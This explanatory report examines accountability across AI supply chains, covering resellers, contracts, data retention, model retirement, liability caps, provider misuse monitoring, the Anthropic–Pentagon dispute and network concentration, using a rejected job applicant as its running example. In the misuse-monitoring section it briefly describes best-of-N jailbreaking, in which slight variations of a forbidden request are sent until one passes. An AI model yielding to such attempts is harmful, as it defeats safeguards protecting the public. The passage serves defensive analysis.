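Amazon and Google resell Anthropic's models, supply it with computing power, have invested in it, and compete with it in AI. By the end of June 2026, Amazon alone had invested $18 billion, according to EconoTimes. By Rijo's count, Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which sell its models. In the draft, Anthropic conceded that these relationships could create conflicts of interest. The cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and terms, which might influence how much capacity they give it and how hard they promote its models.

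Cloud companies get little of their power over Anthropic from voting rights. Amazon's recent investments are in non-voting shares, and the stock that Google has an option to buy is also non-voting. If a cloud company wanted to change how Anthropic behaved, its best means would be the computing capacity it supplies and the access to customers it provides.

Large customers have some power too. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of its biggest customers have no long-term contract. An application maker of that size can demand an explanation from the developer and leave if it doesn't get one. A small maker of recruitment software can also leave, but losing it would barely affect Anthropic's revenue.

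### Who supplies whom

These relationships can change quickly, as one of the most important did in 2026. Microsoft had held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's models, so companies that wanted them from a major cloud provider had to use Microsoft. In June, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) described a rewritten agreement that left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. In late July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that Microsoft was giving up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products.

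In October OpenAI announced that its models were coming to Google Cloud, which put them on all three major US cloud platforms, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). By December the models had been on Bedrock for less than six months, and OpenAI says they had grown faster there than any other provider's. Haranas (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI's New AWS Director On 'Significant' Codex, ChatGPT And Bedrock Opportunity*, that OpenAI had also opened a network for channel partners, firms that sell and install other companies' technology. These partners can be another seller between OpenAI and the organisation that uses its model.

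More competition probably benefits customers, who can now compare prices and switch if a cloud company treats them badly. But it also makes a developer's name less useful for working out who hosts a model. ADP tells job applicants that its CV rating relies partly on an OpenAI model. When Microsoft was the only large reseller, an applicant could have narrowed the possible hosts to two, but now there are at least four.

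Open-weight models further weaken the link between developer and seller. American hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, needing only the published weights. An American application maker can therefore build its product on a Chinese model but sign its contract with a host in California, pay that host and send it the CVs. DeepSeek receives none of the data and can't withdraw a model that is already on other companies' computers. Through DeepSeek's own API, the CVs would go to DeepSeek, so the American host may well be better for privacy. Qu counted sellers, not their customers, so the study can't show how many American products work this way.

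## Why splitting a service among companies could weaken accountability

Four companies may have contributed to the applicant's rejection, and each can explain only part of it. That need not be a serious problem. An aeroplane contains parts from hundreds of companies, and nobody concludes that airlines can't answer for a crash. It takes an argument to show that AI services are worse, and the usual one goes roughly like this:

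1. Several companies together produce the result, and each controls only its own part.
2. Each company knows little about the parts beyond its immediate suppliers and customers.
3. So for some errors, no company has both the knowledge to notice them and the power to correct them.
4. Companies with more bargaining power can leave the duties and costs to others.
5. As a result, the company that has to answer for an error often can't explain or fix it, and a company that could do so doesn't have to answer.

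The claims about missing knowledge and bargaining power are the most open to doubt.

### Many hands

The argument began in 1996, when the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability. She adopted the view that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault, and that accountable people step forward to answer for it. She worried that nobody would step forward after a computer error, either because they honestly didn't know who was at fault or because it suited them not to.

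One reason is the *problem of many hands*, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes at four levels. No single person in a software company makes all the decisions. Different teams write different parts of a program, and some parts come from outside the company. The program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. Hardware can also fail, and it may be hard to tell a faulty machine from faulty code. An error can therefore be hard to trace to the decision that caused it. If hiring software wrongly tells a recruiter that a candidate is "Not a Match", the error may come from training data that someone chose years earlier.

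Machine learning adds to the problem because many people contribute to the ready-trained model itself. Even so, Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm to its source as a solvable technical problem.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, observes that we look for individuals to blame after a disaster, although large organisations usually do the most serious damage. Thompson proposes appointing overseers in advance who must monitor the organisation's structure and change it when necessary. This seems sensible, but it requires somebody with authority over the whole structure.

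### Separate companies

In AI services, as Cobbe and colleagues point out, the people who contribute to a system often work for separate companies. A software maker in the 1990s might have bought a component from another company, but it then had its own copy, which it could test and which stayed the same. When the component is a service, it stays on the supplier's computers and the supplier can change it. Even a badly organised company's board can order its engineers to produce their records, but a maker of recruitment software can't give such orders to its hosting company.

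A provider depends only a little on each customer, but a customer's product may not work at all without the provider. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the side that needs the other less has more power, so it can set the terms and ignore awkward questions. This matters less when customers can easily switch providers. An application maker can now switch cloud providers and keep the same OpenAI model, but it still depends on OpenAI.

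A fault in a shared component can affect every product that uses it. If a facial recognition service performs poorly on some group of people, applications built on it will too, unless their developers notice and correct the problem. Developers may notice only when their products go wrong, and may then struggle to find out which supplier is at fault.

Testing each part separately doesn't prevent this. In a hypothetical example, the developer tests its model on clean text and finds that it identifies the right skills in 95% of CVs. The application maker's software garbles one CV in ten when it extracts the text, and the model gets only half of the garbled ones right. The whole product is right for 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5% of applicants. The developer's figure is correct for clean text, but neither company would learn from testing its own part that applicants with garbled CVs have a 50%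 chance of a wrong rating.

The set of companies can also change from one request to the next. Cobbe and colleagues describe a video system that sends data to a separate recognition service only if it detects a face, and then perhaps to a third system that records who was there. In recruitment, a CV in Portuguese might go through a translation service that isn't used for CVs in English. An investigator couldn't tell from a list of suppliers which companies had handled a particular application.

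One safeguard is to save a time-stamped copy of the system as it was when the harm occurred. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a guide for regulators from Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, cites research suggesting that this may be the most important safeguard. But when several companies supply parts of the system, each can save only its own part, and someone has to ask all of them before they delete anything.

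### What each party can see

A company can usually see its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps who they deal with. The point beyond which it cannot see is its accountability horizon. The table applies this to the rejected applicant, assuming that a cloud company runs the developer's model and the developer has no access to customers' data.

| Party | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
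|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, its own tests, known weaknesses of the model | The CV, the prompt, the employer's decision |
| Host | Which model ran, the application maker's account, prompts and outputs if it keeps them | How the developer trained the model, what the employer did with the rating |
| Application maker | The CV, its own prompt and formula, the ratings | Training data, unannounced changes to the model, the employer's reasons |
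| Employer | The CV, the job description, the rating, its own decision | The prompt, the training data, often the name of the host |
| Applicant | The CV, the rejection, any notice about the use of AI | The rating, other applicants' results, most of the companies involved |

No one listed in the table knows both how the developer trained the model and what happened to the applicant. What each party knows depends on the delivery form. For example, a developer that runs the model itself may also receive the text of the CV. But supply chains don't cause every gap in knowledge. Even an employer that wrote all the software itself would never learn how well a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

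A company's limited view of the supply chain also makes it difficult to keep useful records. As Cobbe and colleagues note, a company may not know who will eventually want an explanation from it, so it may not know what to keep. For example, a company hosting a model might save the model's name but delete a prompt that an applicant's lawyer later needs.

### Assessing risks with half the facts

Many laws and proposals require a company to assess the risks of an AI system. Cobbe and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to do this well in a supply chain. To assess a product that rates CVs, for example, someone needs to know both how the developer built the model and how the employer will use the ratings. But the developer can't foresee all the uses of a general-purpose model, and the employer can't inspect how the model was trained. The employer also may not notice an update that invalidates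 an earlier assessment.

The same split affects the choice of product. The employer is closest to the problem but has no say in the design, and sellers have an interest in describing problems that their products solve. An employer with too many unsuitable applicants might only need a clearer job advertisement.

When a service is split among companies, none of them can make a complete risk assessment, but a partial one can still be useful. An application maker can learn a lot about a model without seeing its training data, for instance by submitting the same CV under different names and comparing the ratings. However, such tests find only the problems that somebody thought to look for, and the results may no longer hold once the model changes.

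Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, examine regulated organisations, such as banks, that use AI supplied by others. They give three reasons why such an organisation may not know about a risk:

- A supplier knows about the risk but doesn't pass the information on, most likely to protect commercial secrets.
- The supplier doesn't know that it has created a risk.
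- The risk comes from combining several companies' technology, and appears only when the product is in use.

A duty to disclose would help when suppliers keep information secret for commercial reasons, but suppliers can't disclose risks they don't know about. The garbled CVs are an example of such a risk, which comes from combining services.

AI agents make accountability harder to establish, because the deployer sets the goal but not the steps. Reed and colleagues also see a perverse incentive for organisations to monitor their AI less, because careful monitoring produces evidence that they knew about a problem and makes it harder to plead ignorance.

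### Control without responsibility

Cobbe and colleagues also accuse providers of arranging supply chains to their own advantage. Nissenbaum had complained that software vendors claimed strong property rights over their programs while denying responsibility for what the programs did. A vendor that sold a program on a disk lost most of its practical control over that copy, whereas a company that sells a service can change, restrict or withdraw it at any time. According to Cobbe and colleagues, providers reserve these powers in their contracts and still disclaim liability. Providers also tend to present themselves as handling personal data only on the customer's instructions, a role with fewer legal duties.

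This combination is hard to defend because a provider that updates its model every few months cannot claim, as a vendor in the 1990s could, that it has no way to repair a disk it has already sold.

Providers can also move work across borders. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of companies that pay insecure, low-wage workers in poorer countries to clean and label training data. They describe this as regulatory arbitrage, or taking advantage of differences between countries' laws. That motive is hard to prove because low wages alone could explain much of it, but the effect on accountability is the same whatever the motive. If careless labelling in one country distorts CV ratings in another, the applicant's regulator may have no practical way to inspect the work.

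Assigning legal duties to the wrong company can also weaken accountability. Cobbe and colleagues criticised a draft of the EU's AI Act because it could have made a customer that put an AI service to a new use responsible for requirements on training and testing. The customer would have been unable to meet those requirements but could have falsely claimed to comply.

### One company to sue

Perhaps the applicant doesn't need to understand the supply chain. The employer chose the software and benefits from it, and the applicant knows who the employer is. If the law makes the employer pay for unlawful rejections, whoever caused them, the applicant knows whom to claim against, just as someone whose new kettle explodes doesn't have to find out who made the thermostat. The employer can then recover the money from the application maker, which can recover it from the host or the developer, until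 the cost reaches the company at fault. Every company would therefore have a reason to be careful.

Much of this is right, and the critics largely accept it. Reed and colleagues want the regulated organisation to remain primarily responsible, but want regulators to consider suppliers too. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, meaning that company must pay even if nobody proves it was at fault.

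The employer may not be that company. Brown cites *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 case in which New York's highest court held that Buick had to run simple tests on a car's components before selling it. Neither the buyer nor the dealer knew much about how Buick made its cars. The employer is more like the dealer than like Buick. The application maker is closer to Buick because it assembled the product, but a host can replace a model overnight after the application maker has tested it, a problem Buick didn't have with car parts.

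A customer can pass the cost back to the supplier if the contract makes the supplier pay, the customer can prove the supplier was at fault, and the supplier has the money. A large bank that orders a custom system can probably negotiate suitable terms and hire experts to find the fault. It may also be able to insist on test results and repairs. Brown warns that smaller customers often have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

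Suppose an employer has to pay rejected applicants $200,000 because of a fault in the model. It pays the application maker $20,000 a year, and the application maker pays the host $5,000 a year. If each supplier's contract limits its liability to one year's fees, the employer recovers $20,000, of which the application maker recovers $5,000 from the host. The loss is then divided as follows:

- Employer: $180,000, or 90%.
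- Application maker: $15,000, or 7.5%.
- Host: $5,000, or 2.5%.

These figures are invented, but they show how a contract can leave most of the cost with the company least able to correct the model. A developer that published the weights and has no contract with the host pays nothing.

Information is even harder to pass along than money. An employer could in theory demand it by contract, but Reed and colleagues expect confidentiality to be an obstacle, and the employer would have to know what to ask for. Since liability doesn't require an explanation, an applicant could be compensated without learning what went wrong. If the employer doesn't know either, its software may reject the next similar applicant for the same reason.

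Making the deployer liable is therefore a good way to get victims compensated, but a less reliable way to get faults corrected, especially when the deployer is small and its suppliers are large.

### Dividing the duties

Brown proposes that regulators give different duties to different companies, based on what information each can provide, which has the best incentives to deal with a risk, which can deal with it most effectively, and how far contracts can settle the rest.

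One of Brown's examples is recruitment software built on a general-purpose model. The developer would test the model for bias and publish the results in a *model card*, a document describing how it trained and tested the model. The software company would test its adapted version. Employers could show this documentation to Britain's equality regulator. Deployers are better suited to other duties, such as human oversight, because they know the setting. Reports of faults would go up the chain to whoever can fix them, and notices of changes would go back down.

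Dividing duties among companies is more promising than giving every duty to one company, but it has several weaknesses. A British regulator may have little power over a foreign developer. The developer of a downloadable model may not know whom to notify about a fault. Brown concedes that publishing information doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. The framework came from a rapid review of existing literature, so it is a starting point for regulators rather than a proven method.

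### Four claims to check

The argument depends on claims about how AI services work in practice, and any of them could be wrong:

- *Control is concentrated.* This is true if many products depend on a few companies that they can't easily replace. Concentration can also help accountability, because a regulator can influence many products by regulating one supplier.
- *Customers cannot verify what they receive.* This is false if an application maker can find out, at reasonable cost, that a host has swapped or altered the model.
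- *Faults spread.* It isn't enough for two products to share a faulty model. The fault also has to get past the application makers' own prompts, tests and corrections, and affect the results.
- *Duties fall on parties unable to meet them.* The evidence would be deployers that must explain or correct a result but can't get the necessary information or change the product. A deployer that never asked its supplier doesn't count.

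## What contracts and documentation say about control of models and data

Some of the claims about accountability can be compared with the companies' contracts and technical documentation, which show who may change a model, keep a CV or cut off a customer, and who has agreed to pay for mistakes. These documents are good evidence of rights and promises but poor evidence of what companies do. A host may promise to delete prompts after 30 days and fail to do so, and a company may never use its right to suspend a customer. Most of the documents are also standard terms, and large customers may be able to negotiate better ones.

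### Data and where it goes

The table compares terms for business customers. OpenAI's guide to its data controls is undated but mentions events of September 2026. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, current to November 2026, sets stricter rules for its most capable models. The entries for Google come from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which relied on documentation that four providers had published by 22 May 2026. The entry for Microsoft comes from an undated copy of its retirement policy.

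| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Cloud companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on customers' data | Only if the customer opts in (autumn 2026) | No (June 2025) | Amazon: does not pass content to model developers (autumn 2026) |
| Keeping prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days by default; approved customers can opt out (autumn 2026) | At least 30 days by default for Fable and Mythos models (November 2026) | Amazon: up to 30 days for some models (autumn 2026). Google: 90 days, or 60 for certain models (May 2026) |
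| Review by staff | None under zero retention, except for suspected child abuse images (August 2026) | Only by approved reviewers, for example when software flags content (autumn 2026) | Amazon: possible for Fable models (autumn 2026) |
| Choice of region | Ten regions for storage, three of which also run models (autumn 2026) | United States or worldwide (May 2026) | Amazon and Google: one region or a wider area (May 2026) |
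| Notice before withdrawing a model | Six months; three for specialised models; as little as two weeks for previews (November 2026) | 30 days to end the whole contract (June 2025) | Microsoft: 60 days (undated) |
| Forbidden uses | Breaking the law or OpenAI's policies; building rival models (May 2025) | Breaking the law or Anthropic's policies; building rival products; unapproved resale (June 2025) | Amazon: the model developer's policy applies too (undated) |

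Providers' promises about training on customer data are strong and nearly identical. Their retention periods vary more. A rejected job applicant has reason to want the host to keep nothing, so that it can't leak the CV, but also to keep records, so that it can confirm what the model received. Thirty days of retention may be enough to catch an abusive customer, but that is a short time for an applicant, who may wait weeks to hear about the rejection.

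How much of the record survives also depends on which OpenAI interface the application maker uses. OpenAI normally keeps only its abuse logs for Chat Completions, but it keeps exchanges made through the Conversations interface until the customer deletes them. The application maker's programmers therefore help decide whether a record will exist, probably without considering whether someone might need it for a complaint.

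"Zero data retention" also has limits. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that look for harmful requests. OpenAI can withdraw the option from an individual customer for particular models by giving written notice.

Customers may not realise that data stored in one region can be processed in another. If an employer's software uses OpenAI's British region, OpenAI stores CVs in Britain but may run the model elsewhere, because only its American, European and Emirati regions include processing. Billing information and other usage data can leave any of the regions.

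### Versions that expire

An application maker that wants consistent ratings can ask for a dated version of a model, but it can't keep that version indefinitely. According to OpenAI's list of retirements, the version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025 shuts down on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice. If software built on it rejects an applicant in November and the applicant complains in January, the application maker can no longer run the CV through the same model. It can try OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Sol, but this would show how a different model rates the CV. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to customers who need an old model for longer, but this is unlikely to help a small company.

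OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less. But its list of retirements shows only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI announced their retirement on 14 October 2026 and will shut them down on 14 January 2027. There may be a good reason for the shorter notice, but the list doesn't include one.

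The notice period can also depend on the seller. Microsoft promises 60 days' notice before retiring generally available OpenAI models on its cloud, although its policy also sets the earliest retirement date at a year after launch. A customer that moved from OpenAI's API to Microsoft's could get four months' less notice.

Customers are also losing one way to correct a model. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers won't be able to start new training jobs. Those that already have a fine-tuned model can use it until OpenAI retires the base model. An application maker that discovered a bias after that date would have to work around it with prompts and its own code, or move to another supplier.

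### Who pays

OpenAI's services agreement dates from May 2025, and ConductAtlas has recorded a January 2026 edition with the same limit on liability. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add protection for API customers against claims over the model's output.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| May suspend a customer | If the law requires it, after a breach, or in a security emergency (May 2025) | On reasonable belief in a breach or a threat to the service, if serving the customer would cost much more, or if a supplier cuts Anthropic off (June 2025) |
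| Warranty of quality | The service will match its documentation in all important respects (May 2025) | None (June 2025) |
| Provider pays for | Claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property (November 2026) | The same (June 2025) |
| Customer pays for | Claims about its application or content, or use that breaks the agreement (May 2025) | Claims about its inputs, or use that breaks the rules (June 2025) |
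| Limit on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions such as gross negligence (May 2025) | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for the indemnities (June 2025) |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises that an output is correct. Both leave customers to judge whether an output suits their purpose, and Anthropic also requires customers to warn their users that factual statements in outputs may be false. Under OpenAI's terms of November 2026, customers are also responsible for what an agent does on their behalf and must supervise it as closely as the task requires.

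An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. OpenAI and Anthropic both indemnify customers against claims over copyright and other intellectual property, but not against claims of discrimination. Customers indemnify the companies more broadly. If a rejected job applicant sued OpenAI over a CV rating, OpenAI could ask the customer that made the rating application to pay, because the claim concerns the customer's application. In a similar suit, Anthropic might argue that the claim concerns the customer's inputs, but its clause doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law.

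These contracts can pass the cost of compensating the applicant down the chain, although the hope was that whoever paid could recover it from the company at fault further up.

The limit of 12 months' fees is also an ordinary term. At the invented price used earlier, an application maker that rated 10,000 CVs a month would pay $165 a month, or $1,980 a year. If a fault in the model cost it $200,000, it could normally recover no more than $1,980 under either contract, about 1% of the loss. OpenAI's cap wouldn't apply if the application maker could prove gross negligence, but the maker would need evidence that OpenAI holds.

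If one of Anthropic's suppliers cuts it off and Anthropic suspends a customer as a result, Anthropic is not liable for the consequences. An application maker could therefore lose its product because of a dispute between Anthropic and a company the application maker has never dealt with.

### The same model by another route

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's use policy, real-time filters and 30-day data retention apply on every route. Much else differs by route, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* and the cloud companies' documentation. The entries below are from autumn 2026, except those on location and request records, which are from May.

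| | Anthropic's own API | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the prompts | Anthropic | Amazon |
| Who may read them | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Amazon's staff |
| Where the customer permits retention | In each workspace | In the account or project |
| Where the model may run | United States or worldwide | The region or group of regions the customer selects |
| Records of requests | Token counts with each answer | Token counts, plus Amazon's audit logs |
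| Use policy | Anthropic's | Anthropic's and Amazon's |

"Claude on AWS" can mean either Bedrock or Claude Platform on AWS. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles retained data as it does on its own API. An employer whose software supplier says that CVs go to "AWS" therefore can't tell which company has them.

For models from other developers, Google can save full requests and responses to a database that the customer owns, but Ansari found that this works only with a regional endpoint. An application maker that chooses the worldwide endpoint, perhaps because it is more reliable, does not get these records.

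The rules on Bedrock also changed soon after the first Fable model appeared. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (June 2026) reported that customers had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where staff could review them. No earlier model on Bedrock had required this. AWS's documentation at the time described the setting as an instruction to share data with the model's developer.

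AWS later replaced that requirement with a setting that allows review by Amazon alone, and its documentation now states that sharing with developers is "not supported today". Customers who chose the old setting can keep it. That setting permits more than Amazon currently does, so these customers might already have agreed to sharing if Amazon reintroduced it. An application maker that copied the rule into its privacy notice in June would now be misinforming applicants.

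For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag.

Developers also keep control over how their models are used when another company resells them. AWS advises public-sector customers to check the developer's policy before building, because developers may restrict surveillance, biometric identification, or automated decision-making and profiling. Some of these limits are absolute, and others allow exceptions with the developer's approval. Software that rates job applicants could well count as profiling, so its maker may need permission from the model's developer, even though the developer never sees how the software uses the model.

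### How providers watch for misuse

To detect uses that a provider has forbidden, Javadi and colleagues proposed in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* looking for signs in the way customers use a service. Their examples concern image recognition:

- A high rate of requests to detect faces could indicate surveillance of a population.
- Many faces in a single image or video could mean that a customer is watching crowds.
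- A large number of different faces over time could also indicate mass surveillance.
- Repeated searches for the same face could mean that a customer is tracking someone.
- Searches for certain objects, such as placards, could mean that a customer is screening protests.

Providers already collect some of this information because they have to count requests to charge for them. Javadi and colleagues suggested looking for unforeseen misuse by comparing a customer's activity with its own past activity and with that of other customers, which could reveal, for example, a shop that suddenly starts analysing thousands of faces.

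Counting works less well for text. A legitimate recruitment product and one that secretly rejects all applicants over 50 could send the same number of prompts, all of similar length. To tell them apart, the provider has to look at the content or ask the customer what it is doing.

Javadi and colleagues treated their signals as reasons to investigate, not as proof, and a hypothetical example supports their caution. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 customers are misusing the service, and a signal catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 customers who are misusing the service and 999 who are not, so only about one flag in 12 is right. Someone has to check the other eleven, which may involve reading the prompts of customers who did nothing wrong.

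Providers now use automated classifiers to examine individual requests, but some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of *best-of-N jailbreaking*, where a customer sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, each of which might look harmless, in the hope that one gets through. The need to detect such patterns is Anthropic's main argument for keeping prompts for 30 days.

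Under retention requirements, a provider holds material that its customers promised to keep confidential. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that these requirements can conflict with customers' obligations, and presents an alternative that OpenAI was then testing with a few customers. In the version for customers with zero retention, the prompts stay on computers the customer controls. Software looks for patterns across them and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. Anthropic is introducing a similar option. These systems protect confidentiality better, but a customer under suspicion keeps the evidence and can choose whether to share it.

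Monitoring creates problems for the provider too. Javadi and colleagues expected that monitoring would often make the provider a controller under EU data protection law, and that a provider might prefer to "play dumb" because knowing about illegal use could create a duty to act.

### Checking customers first

A provider can also ask who its customers are before serving them. Banks have to do this, and Ansari describes proposals to require the same of companies that rent out computing power for AI. Anthropic's customers must already answer reasonable questions about their identity and use of the service. Ansari also found that Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to collect identity documents and biometric data in certain circumstances.

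Such checks can partly replace restrictions on the model, allowing a provider to sell approved customers something it wouldn't offer to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos. OpenAI's *Changelog* records two levels of access to security models for approved defenders from August 2026.

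The case for suppliers investigating their customers is weaker for ordinary business software. A company that trains a large model rents a lot of hardware for a long time, so it is practical for a supplier to investigate it. Inference, as Ansari points out, involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs. The developer may check the application maker thoroughly and still know nothing about the employers that buy the product. Asking for the employers' names and purposes as well would help, but it would also give a large supplier a list of its customers' customers, and some application makers would have good commercial reasons to refuse.

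### What is already on sale

Ansari's study examined 20 mechanisms that regulators might use to govern AI at the moment it runs. The evidence came mainly from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter survey of Amazon. Ansari left out Microsoft's OpenAI service because most of its features would overlap with OpenAI's. Fifteen of the mechanisms already had a technical basis in commercial products:

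- *Monitoring*: four of six, including token counts, account identity and records of the region that served a request. No provider sold measurements of the energy each request used.
- *Verification*: four of seven, such as authenticated records of an agent's tool use and published results of capability tests. The missing ones include cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer.
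- *Enforcement*: all seven, including access controls, output filters, rate limits and ways to shut off a running service.

A regulator could therefore require many of these mechanisms without waiting for new inventions. But "currently deployable" means only that a major provider already uses the basic technology, not that the mechanism is hard to evade or that an outsider can trust the results. A second person rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious about the other two. Both are among the 15 rated currently deployable, so the second person's ratings would reduce that total to 13.

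The pattern matters more for accountability than the total. Providers can monitor and restrict customers in many ways, but customers have few ways to check on providers. Google and Amazon both sell *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a computer that can certify which program is running inside them. None of the four providers connected this technology to its model API, so an application maker couldn't use it to confirm which model had rated a CV. Ansari attributes this gap to product decisions, since the technology exists.

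The ratings also assume that the company running the model cooperates. If the company secretly serves a cheaper model, its own usage records are poor evidence of the substitution.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the origins of a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over a supplier's control of how its model is used. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

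On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

Both sides had an understandable concern. If a developer can't limit how customers use its model, they may use it for something the developer considers seriously wrong. A military that depends on a model has reason to fear that the supplier will alter it or restrict its use at a bad moment. The influence over the model that worried the government also lets a developer correct a fault for all its customers at once.

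The majority's concern could apply to almost any model whose developer keeps the weights private and continues to update it, but it would apply much less to an open-weight model that the customer runs on its own machines.

In August, a federal court in California ruled against the Pentagon, finding that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. That designation was made under a different law, so the decision didn't prevent the appeals court from upholding the other one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling against it still stood in mid-November.

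## Maps of the companies behind AI services

One-sided contracts matter more if most AI products depend on a few suppliers that are hard to replace. Researchers and competition authorities have tried to find out how far this is true. The researchers used public documents, while the authorities could order companies to hand over private ones.

### A map made from public documents

The November 2026 map by Cen and colleagues covers organisations and the relationships between them. They built it in five steps:

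1. They chose 36 model providers as starting points, including OpenAI, DeepSeek and Hugging Face. For each one, software searched Google for words such as "partnership" and "investment", one month at a time from November 2022. Extra searches covered TechCrunch, VentureBeat and Yahoo Finance.
2. The software downloaded the pages it found. This produced over 13,000 documents, mainly news articles, press releases and company blogs.
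3. A language model read each document twice and listed the pairs of organisations that had a relationship. It recorded the type of relationship, such as investment or supply, and which side provided something to the other.
4. The researchers merged different names for the same organisation, so that DeepMind and Alphabet both became Google. They removed individual people, mere competitors and relationships that had ended, and dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times.
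5. They counted each type of relationship between two organisations once a month, however many documents mentioned it.

The result is a network of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

Counting by month gives a lot of weight to relationships that stay in the news. Documents mention Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in 48 months, their partnership in 47, and supply between them in 39, so this pair alone accounts for at least 134 links. A recruitment company that announced its use of an OpenAI model once would account for one link, even if it has depended on the model ever since.

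To check the language model's work, Cen and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen relationships with their sources. In 45 cases the article's title, both names, the type of relationship and its status were all correct. They couldn't check four of the other five, for instance because the page had disappeared, and the last listed a completed investment as proposed.

One error in 46 checkable cases is a good result, but the sample is small. If 8% of all the relationships contained an error, a sample of this size would still have one error or none about a tenth of the time. The check also didn't cover which company was the supplier, which matters for any claim about who depends on whom, and it couldn't show how many real relationships the search had missed.

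### How to measure concentration

Cen and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of how far a few companies dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squares of each company's share. For shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, and a monopoly would score 1.

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration. Here that number is about 3.3 (1 ÷ 0.30).

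A company's share in the map is its share of the links. The table covers only established relationships between companies, so it leaves out governments, universities and proposed deals.

| Type of link | Companies | Share held by the top tenth | Index | Equal companies with the same index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80% | 0.020 | 51 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 73% | 0.012 | 83 |
| Supply | 1,705 | 79% | 0.025 | 40 |
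| Computing and hardware | 740 | 86% | 0.054 | 18 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 0.026 | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 0.036 | 28 |

The index for links that concern AI models is 0.036, the same as 28 equally active companies would produce. That part of the network has 1,204 companies, and equal shares among them would give an index of only 0.0008. Links are therefore very unevenly distributed, most of all in computing and hardware.

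These figures are less dramatic than they look, though. The top tenth of companies holds 80% of the links, but that tenth is about 368 companies. Twenty-eight equal suppliers would also give customers plenty of choice in most markets.

Cen and colleagues started with 36 providers and take the lower figure of 28 as a sign of both concentration and good coverage. But a search for news about 36 organisations will find many links to those 36, so much of the result may be due to the search method. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their starting points bias the map towards large model providers. A search that started from 36 makers of recruitment software would probably have put different companies at the centre of the map.

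### Is concentration rising?

Cen and colleagues looked at three-month periods between December 2022 and June 2026 and concluded that concentration had increased over time. The share of the top tenth fell during the first year but then generally rose, and so did the Gini coefficient. This coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when every company has the same number of links, to 1, when one company has them all.

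The third measure Cen and colleagues used, the number of equal companies, also rose. A larger number means that links are spread more evenly, so the rise is evidence against concentration, although they count it as further evidence of concentration.

All three trends can be true at once. Suppose one of an industry's ten companies has 60% of the links and the others share the rest equally. The top tenth is that one company, and the index is equivalent to about 2.6 equal companies. Later there are 100 companies. Ten leaders have 7% of the links each, and the other 90 share the rest equally. The top tenth's share has risen from 60% to 70%, but the index is now equivalent to 20 equal companies. Something similar may have happened in AI, with a growing group of leaders moving further ahead of many small companies that appear in the news once or twice. That would be better for customers than a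 single dominant supplier, and it isn't a clear case of rising concentration.

### Chokepoints

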